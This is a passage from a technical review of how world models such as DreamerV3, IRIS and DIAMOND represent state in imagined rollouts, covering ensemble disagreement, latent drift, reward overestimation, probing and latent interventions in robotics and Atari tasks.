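| Start | Position error with images | Position error without images | Disagreement without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Stays low | Grows | Stays low |
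| Unfamiliar | Starts high, then falls | Grows | Starts high, then soon falls to the familiar level |

Some of the fall in disagreement was to be expected, because when researchers pick the most extreme states out of thousands, the states that follow will usually be less extreme. But this can't explain the results from familiar starts, where the error grew while disagreement stayed low throughout.

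The ensemble's training target offers a simpler explanation. The target is the next deterministic state, which the model's own GRU computes. A network that receives all the GRU's inputs can learn to copy this output perfectly, even when the GRU predicts the robot's movement wrongly. Agreement among the five networks then shows only that they have learned to imitate the model in this part of the latent space. Shared errors cause a similar problem in other kinds of model. *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty* (2025) shows with synthetic experiments that strong model bias can make such uncertainty estimates misleadingly low.

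Ensembles have worked much better in models that predict the body's state directly. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that end an imagined rollout when its uncertainty passes a threshold or when the uncertainty accumulated over the rollout becomes too large. With this method, a small unicycle robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real-world interaction and outperformed a conventional controller. In an RSSM, the threshold would rarely end a rollout that had drifted, because the ensemble's disagreement stays low. The accumulated uncertainty would rise at about the same rate in good and bad rollouts, so it would do little more than limit their length.

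Part of the position error would appear even with an excellent model, because the simulator replays the actions without feedback. If a uniform pole of length L stands almost upright on a cart that doesn't move, a small angular error θ₀ grows as

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t √(3g / 2L)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a one-metre pole, an error of 1° becomes about 23° in one second, the length of a 50-step rollout in Cartpole. The actor keeps correcting the imagined pole, but the same pushes no longer suit a real pole that leans slightly differently. A useful baseline would replay the actions in the simulator from two starts a degree apart and measure how far the real trajectories separate. Without it, the size of the drift can't be blamed entirely on the world model.

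### Attraction to familiar latents

Berger and colleagues suggest that imagined rollouts move towards a region of latents that were common in training. They call this region an attractor, meaning that rollouts from many different starting points converge on it. A rollout that starts from an unusual posture would then end up in a typical one regardless of what the real body did, and the ensemble's networks would agree there.

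To look for attraction, they took the best training run on each task, projected its latents onto the two directions of greatest variation, drew arrows for the average movement from one step to the next, and traced individual rollouts over this map. The rollout from an unfamiliar start joined the main stream of movement, whereas an ensemble model of the body's state, tested on a similar running task, became unstable from such a start. The maps for the other three tasks and for the categorical latents showed the same kind of attraction.

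Berger and colleagues describe this analysis as qualitative and its results as observations, not definitive findings. Two rollouts can meet on a two-dimensional map and still differ in dimensions the map omits. A good actor brings a real robot back to its regular gait after a disturbance, so convergence in imagined rollouts is a fault only if the real body does something else. The growing position errors suggest that this often happens, but they are averages over many rollouts, not measurements of the ones on the map.

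Measuring the distance from each imagined latent to the closest latents the model produced from real images could test for attraction. If Berger and colleagues are right, this distance should shrink after an unfamiliar start while the position error grows.

The KL term may contribute to the effect, since it trains the prior to produce latents like those the encoder produces from real images. Berger and colleagues also suspect that the RSSM's origins in the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a probability distribution and reconstructs the data from it, contribute. They think better uncertainty estimates alone would not solve the problem.

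A similar effect can occur even while the model receives images. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) describes an RSSM trained on recordings with two combinations of robot colour and background. When it received images with a third combination, its reconstructions showed one of the two training combinations, then switched to the other partway through the episode. The decoder had only learned to draw those two, so the reconstructions can't establish that the latent had lost the third.

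### Rewards that are too high

Berger and colleagues also compared predicted rewards with the rewards the same actions produced in the simulator. They used 1,000 starting states from each training run, this time without selecting them by disagreement. Predictions were accurate when the model received images but systematically too high in purely imagined rollouts.

Attraction toward familiar latents could produce this bias. A trained agent spends much of its time running or balancing well, so most familiar latents have high rewards. If a robot stumbles and the imagined rollout returns to the usual gait, the reward head keeps predicting the reward for running, even though the real robot may be on the ground.

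Two other causes could have the same effect. The actor learned to maximise the reward predicted by this same model, so it may have learned actions whose rewards the model overestimates. Frauenknecht and colleagues call this model exploitation. The lack of feedback in the replay also lowers the true reward. The actor keeps correcting the imagined pole, but the replayed actions can't adjust to the real pole, so it falls. The measured gap suits judging a fixed sequence of actions, but it can exaggerate the error in predicting the reward the agent would get if it could see through its camera.

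Running the model on action sequences recorded when a robot fell would help separate these causes, because the true outcome is known and the actor can't adapt the actions to the model's mistakes. If the model still predicted high rewards, attraction would be the more likely explanation.

### Errors in the dynamics and errors in the reading

A decoded position can be wrong because the dynamics model predicted the wrong posture, or because the head incorrectly decodes a latent that still encodes the right one. Improving the head can fix only the second kind of error.

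Some of Berger and colleagues' results suggest that the errors come from the dynamics rather than the head. The head stayed accurate on predictions one step ahead of the last image, so the change from posterior to prior latents was not enough to make it fail. The imagined images and the decoded bodies also largely matched in their examples. The image decoder and the head learned from the same latents and could fail together, but their mistakes would have to match. If rollouts do return to familiar latents, the head should be most accurate there.

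The evidence is less clear for an RSSM that Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, trained for simulated driving. Their jointly trained head detects obstacles on the road. They applied it to image-informed latents from 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without, then continued each sequence in imagination:

| Latent | AUC | Difference between average outputs |
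|---|---|---|
| With image | 0.85 | 4.89 |
| After 1 imagined step | 0.79 | 3.59 |
| After 5 | 0.77 | 3.01 |
| After 10 | 0.74 | 2.54 |
| After 15 | 0.71 | 2.11 |

AUC is the probability that the head gives a higher output for a random sequence with an obstacle than for a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and ensemble disagreement was barely better, at 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15. When the planner used the model instead of the obstacles' true coordinates, the car avoided none of the obstacles. These results come from a single trained model.

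Kwon and colleagues argue that the transition model is the main cause. They reason that if the head made errors only because it wasn't trained on imagined latents, its accuracy would fall once and then stay level. But imagined latents can differ more from the training latents with every step, which would make the head's errors grow. Nearly half of the total decline also came at the first step, where the latent changes from posterior to prior. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that only a probe trained on imagined latents would settle the question, and they lacked the labels to train one.

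*Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) shows that both kinds of error can occur together. It measures the distance between each imagined latent and the latent the model would have computed from the true state, on a scale where 1 is the average distance between unrelated states. The distance rose during the rollout and levelled off near 1. To examine the reading separately, the study compared an ordinary decoder with one trained on rollouts, at equal distances from the truth:

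| Distance from the true latent | Error, ordinary decoder | Error, decoder trained on rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Training on rollouts reduced the error by 26 per cent at the smaller distance but by only 10 per cent at the larger one. Some of the ordinary decoder's error therefore came from misreading the latents, and a better decoder helped less when the latents were further from the correct ones. The new training also made the latents drift somewhat less, so the two models differed in their dynamics as well. A distance near 1 is compatible with attraction, because a latent that was perfectly familiar but represented the wrong state would be about that far from the correct one.

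For the robots, the decisive test is to freeze the world model, train a new head to predict the simulator's true positions from imagined latents, and score it on rollouts from other episodes. The actions should come from recorded episodes so that an unstable replay doesn't add errors.

Even a good score for the new head would not rule out all errors in the dynamics model. For example, if the imagined robot always moved one step late, the new head could learn to correct the delay. Comparing the old head's output with the true positions one step earlier would reveal this error.

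Berger and colleagues could run this test with their published code, since the simulator supplies the true positions. Zhang and colleagues could run it in their toy environment on shape type, which their probe could no longer read after 15 steps.

### Plausible bodies on slippery floors

When the model's dynamics are wrong, an overseer may see a normal body doing something the real one would not. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in a walking robot. Their DreamerV3 agent received measurements of the body instead of images, so poor vision can't explain the result.

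One test measured how far the torso's height and vertical speed departed at each step from motion at constant velocity. In real walking, this departure peaks sharply when a foot hits the ground, and the timing of the peaks changes with the friction of the floor. The imagined motion had a large disturbance in the first step or two, then continued smoothly without these peaks.

They then varied the floor's friction. On very slippery floors the real robot's gait collapsed, and its reward fell from about 650 to 200. Halving the friction increased the real torso's departure from constant velocity by about 16 per cent on average. In imagined rollouts of 64 steps, changing the friction had no detectable effect in any of three training runs.

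Those models had trained at only one level of friction, so they could not have learned how friction affects movement. Schäfer and colleagues therefore trained another model on floors with a wide range of friction, and again found no detectable effect in imagination. But the difference between the real and imagined responses was no longer statistically clear. Each rollout also began from only five observations, covering an eighth of a second. That is less than one gait cycle and may be too short to reveal how slippery the floor is, so the model may have lacked this information rather than failed to use it. An overseer would face the same problem either way, because the imagined robot would move in much the same way on a floor where the real one loses its footing.

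The sine and cosine outputs form a vector whose length can expose some bad readings. The length is 1 when the prediction is certain. If the head's uncertainty about an angle is normally distributed with standard deviation σ radians, the best outputs have length e^(−σ²/2), which is 0.87 for an uncertainty of 30° and 0.29 for 90°. Converting the outputs to an angle discards this length, so an overseer should check it before the conversion. A rollout that has settled on a familiar wrong posture would probably still pass the check.

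A record of past predictions would give a better estimate of the error. Each time the agent carries out a plan, the overseer can compare the positions decoded in advance with those decoded after the images arrive, and calculate the typical error for each number of steps ahead. This needs no simulator, but it covers only plans that the agent carried out, not those the overseer stopped.

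## Ball and paddle positions in Atari, and whether the model uses them

A probe can recover a variable that has no influence on what the model predicts next. The Atari games Breakout and Pong are convenient for testing whether a variable has that influence, because both depend on a small ball and errors in predicting it are easy to see. In Breakout the player bounces the ball off a paddle to break bricks, and in Pong two paddles hit it back and forth.

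### Shifting a latent along a probe's direction

To test for use, researchers change the latent and see whether the predictions change as they should. For a linear probe with weights w, the smallest change to a latent x that raises the probe's output by Δ is

x′ = x + Δ w / ‖w‖².

Suppose the probe reads the ball's horizontal position, and we shift the latent along the probe's direction until the reading increases by five pixels. If the model uses this direction for the ball's position, the decoder should draw the ball five pixels further right, and the rollout should continue from there, so the ball may now miss the paddle. The score and the paddle should not jump. A shift of the same length in a random direction should not move the ball this way.

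Passing this test is strong evidence that the predictions depend on the ball's position as encoded along this direction, at least for latents like those tested. It doesn't show that the actor also uses the position. Failing the test is less conclusive, because the model may store the position along a different direction or keep a second copy, or the shifted latent may be unlike any that occurred in training.

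The probe may also point in a useless direction even though it reads well. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why. When the coordinates of the latent are uncorrelated, ridge regression gives each one the weight

w = c / (s² + λ/n),

where c is the coordinate's covariance with the target, s² its variance and n the number of samples. Take 10,000 samples of a ball position with standard deviation 1. A coordinate that tracks the ball, with variance 1 and covariance 0.9, gets a weight of 0.9 if λ is zero. A coordinate of pure noise with standard deviation 0.001 has a chance covariance of about 0.00001, which gives it a weight of about 10. The noise hardly affects the reading, because 10 × 0.001 is only 0.01, but a shift along w moves mostly the noise coordinate. Setting λ to 100 reduces the noise weight to 0.001 and leaves the other at 0.89.

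Emneby and colleagues found this problem when they probed the language model Llama-2-7B for people's birth years. They replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another's and measured how far the model's predicted decade was from the second person's. With an unpenalised probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. The best ridge probe reduced it to 7.1, although its reading error on the fitting data was almost four times that of the unpenalised probe.

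*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a similar gap in an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. Most probes predicted well, but only the probe for the directions in which boxes would move strongly affected the agent's actions.

### Labels from the game's memory

An Atari game keeps its object positions in the console's memory. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, turned these values into a probing benchmark. The labels cover 22 games, as *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (2023) describes. Anand and colleagues compared several ways of training an image encoder by the F1 score of probes on its output, averaged over the games:

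| Variable | Untrained network | Variational autoencoder | Pixel prediction | Contrastive method (ST-DIM) | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects' positions | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Agent's position | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Other positions | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Score, clock and lives | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Small objects were the hardest for every method. The variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstruction as an RSSM does, scored barely better on them than an untrained network, which supports the concern about vanishing objects. But an RSSM also learns to forecast, and the higher scores for pixel prediction suggest that forecasting helps.

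As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a probe of DreamerV2 or DreamerV3 against these labels. The closest evidence comes from *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ran a ball detector on Breakout frames predicted by three world models. The detector found the ball in 86 per cent of DIAMOND's frames and in none of DreamerV3's 1,992. The paper dropped Breakout from its study for this reason, but did not conclude that the RSSM design was at fault. DreamerV3's latent may still have held the ball's position, and a probe against the memory labels could check this.

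### Ball and paddle in IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used the memory labels on two world models that are not RSSMs. IRIS turns each image into 16 discrete tokens, each chosen from 512 possibilities, and a ten-layer transformer predicts the next ones. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which generates the next image by removing noise in steps. Zhang fitted ridge probes and small nonlinear probes to 10,000 frames per game, with fivefold cross-validation. These are the R² values for Breakout at each model's best layer:

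| Input and probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Probes on the latents recover the paddle position and score almost perfectly, but this is little evidence about the models because a linear probe on raw pixels does as well. The probes are less accurate for the ball's vertical position, where an R² of 0.58 means a typical error of 0.65 standard deviations. In Pong, they recover the ball's position much more accurately from both models, with an R² of at least 0.95. Zhang suggests that Pong is easier because it has no bricks and fewer objects.

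The controls are hard to interpret, because a well-regularised probe with useless inputs should score close to zero, not −1.2. The probes probably overfitted, since even shuffled labels gave about −0.5. A stronger ridge penalty would better show how much of the ball's position an untrained network retains. Zhang also doesn't say whether the cross-validation kept whole episodes together.

Nonlinear probes remove much of the squared error that linear probes leave, though Zhang calls the gain marginal. For the ball's horizontal position in IRIS, a nonlinear probe raises R² from 0.85 to 0.91, which removes 40 per cent of the remaining error. In Pong, R² rises from 0.97 to 0.995, which removes five-sixths of it. Linear probes recover most of the position, but a nonlinear probe is needed to read it precisely.

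In IRIS, the choice of layer hardly affected how well probes recovered the ball's horizontal position in Breakout. The score was 0.83 from the image encoder and 0.84 to 0.85 from the transformer's layers. The ball is visible in the current image, so these scores mostly measure perception. Zhang did not probe the ball's velocity, which would have tested whether the transformer uses earlier frames.

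Scores varied much more across DIAMOND's layers. Linear scores were as low as −1.45 in the early layers, rose to 0.81 at the narrowest point of the network, then fell again. In one later layer, the linear probe scored −0.27 and the nonlinear probe 0.91, so a linear probe alone would have suggested that the position was missing there.

### What Zhang's shifts show

In Breakout, Zhang then shifted IRIS's layer 5 activations along the probes' directions and measured the KL divergence between the token predictions before and after the shift. The divergence grew with the size of the shift, with a correlation of 0.97 for each of the three positions. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions.

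Shifts along almost any direction could have produced that correlation. If a small shift affects the predictions at all, the divergence normally grows with the square of the shift's size. For evenly spaced shifts starting at zero, the correlation between size and squared size is about √(15/16), or 0.97. Zhang does not report results for random directions, which would have been the obvious comparison.

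The effects were also small. At the largest reported shift, 40 units, the divergence was 0.033 nats for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. For two equally likely tokens, a divergence of 0.033 would correspond to one token's probability changing from 50 to about 63 per cent, and 0.002 to a change from 50 to about 53 per cent. Replacing the token for the part of the image with the score and some bricks produced a divergence above 1 nat.

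Zhang infers from the difference between the paddle and ball results that the model relies more on the paddle. But 40 units may correspond to a different number of pixels along one probe's direction than along another's. The divergence also shows only that the predictions changed, not that the ball moved to the right place. The experiment therefore shows that IRIS is sensitive to these directions, but not that it uses them as positions.

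### Shifting h_t and z_t

Zhang's probing method applies directly to an RSSM. The probes use the same memory labels but take h_t, z_t and the image encoder's output as input instead of the layers. The token-to-token attention maps have no counterpart because an RSSM has no attention heads.

The shift works on h_t and on the Gaussian z_t of PlaNet and DreamerV1, which are continuous, though a large shift may push h_t outside the range the GRU produces. It doesn't suit the categorical z_t of DreamerV2 and V3, where adding a fraction of w might change a variable's values from 1, 0 and 0 to 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1. The model never samples such a state, so a strange prediction from it would be weak evidence about whether the model uses the position.

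One can instead replace a variable's active class with another, much as Zhang replaced tokens, or shift the logits, the numbers the model uses to compute the class probabilities. A logit shift always produces a valid sample, but its effect varies. If two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their logits differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, and a much smaller shift will usually leave the sample unchanged.

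*Variational Causal Dynamics* (2022) reports that changing a single dimension of an RSSM's latent altered several true variables at once, so editing one dimension at a time is a poor substitute for editing along a probe's direction.

Yao and colleagues edited the logits of DreamerV3's prior in Crafter, Cartpole and CoinRun, a platform game. The model received 64 real images and predicted four steps without any edit. They then edited one prediction, left h_t unchanged at that step, and let the model run on for eight more. The table gives the average gain in image accuracy over those eight steps, in percentage points:

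| Edit | Crafter | Cartpole | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that gives the desired probe readings | 0.19 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Shift along normalised probe directions | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Random shift of the same size as the one above | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Edit trained to reduce image error (LoReFT) | −0.12 | 3.22 | 0.30 |
| Logits computed from the real image | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.20 |

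Shifts along the normalised probe directions had a small effect that random shifts did not, though in Crafter the confidence interval for the gain includes zero. This is equally weak evidence that the model uses these directions and that it uses little of what a good probe would find. Yao and colleagues fitted the probes to 512 logits with only 15 to 36 examples per task and a ridge penalty of 0.001, which is likely to produce unreliable directions. Their probes also predicted features of the image, such as the outline of the cart and pole, instead of the simulator's variables.

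The trained edit did much better in Cartpole, probably because it had learned a general correction to the model's predictions. The gain did not come from moving a chosen variable, since the edit gained the same 3.22 points when set to leave the image's features unchanged.

The experiment gives clearer evidence about where an effect persists. One step after the trained edit in Cartpole, Yao and colleagues reset either z_t or h_t to its unedited value. Without a reset, the average gain over steps 9 to 24 was 4.75 points. Resetting z_t reduced that gain by 0.01 points, while resetting h_t reduced it by 4.55. The edit entered through z_t, but h_t carried it forward, as the RSSM's design would suggest.

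Results for DreamerV3 also depend on which part of the latent state is read. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested six ways of reading a task variable from four checkpoints. Only the posterior's logits met the accuracy threshold at every checkpoint. The sampled z_t, h_t, and their combination met it at none. This is partly expected for h_t, which is computed without the current image. However, a probe on the logits can be accurate because it reads details that the rest of the model receives only through the noisy sample.

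Vakalis also used a test that avoids artificial latents. It changes the agent's action in both the simulator and the model, then compares the effects on a variable that a probe can read. For the running cheetah, probes on LeWorldModel read the torso's speed with an R² of about 0.6. But when the model predicted how different actions would change that speed five steps later, its R² was between −6.3 and −3.4, far worse than predicting no change. Five versions of another model did less badly, but their predictions were also inaccurate. Vakalis did not run the test on DreamerV3's rollouts. It would be simple to run in Pong, where moving the paddle up or down has an obvious effect.

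### Good play and weak models in Pong

Researchers who haven't used probes or interventions usually cite the agent's good play as evidence that its world model is accurate. Hafner and colleagues, for example, wrote that because DreamerV2 learned its behavior purely inside its world model, its success demonstrated that the model represents the environment accurately.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, put this argument to the test. They trained five agents on 100,000 steps of Pong, froze each world model and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. The new policy then played the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21:

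| World model | Original agent | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Random play scores −20.7, so the new policy learned nothing useful from DreamerV3's frozen model. The original DreamerV3 agent also lost on average. The gap extended beyond Pong: across 26 Atari games, the new DreamerV3 policy scored lower in 23, tied in two and scored higher in one. Each result comes from a single training run.

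All five frozen models made visible errors when a separately trained policy controlled the game inside them. In DreamerV3's rollouts, the ball sometimes disappeared. Lu and colleagues added a loss on the ball's pixels, averaged so that the ball's small size no longer weakened its training signal. This raised DreamerV3's score from −19.2 to −13.4 in a version of the test where policies learned from predicted images. Only one of the three weights they tried for the new loss helped, and they chose it using the same score, so the gain may be overstated.

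One reason an agent can play better than its frozen model would suggest is that the model normally keeps learning. As the actor trains on the model's predictions, new experience corrects the errors the actor has begun to exploit. Lu and colleagues tested this by extending the actor's training to one and a half times the usual length and freezing the model partway through. With continued model updates, the DreamerV3 agent scored 1.0. It scored −19.0 when they froze the model at half the usual length, and −21.0 when they froze it at three-quarters or at the full length. The other agents' results were mixed, and Simulus did not get worse, so continued learning explains only part of the gap.

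A good DreamerV3 score is therefore better evidence about posterior latents than about rollouts, which could still be inaccurate. An agent that returns the ball must have some information about where it is. The frozen-model test doesn't contradict this, since new images correct the latent during real play. DreamerV2's human-level results also came after 200 million steps, so its model may have been much better than one trained on 100,000. Probing for the ball in both posterior and imagined latents would show whether its position is missing from the Pong model's posterior latents or is lost during prediction.
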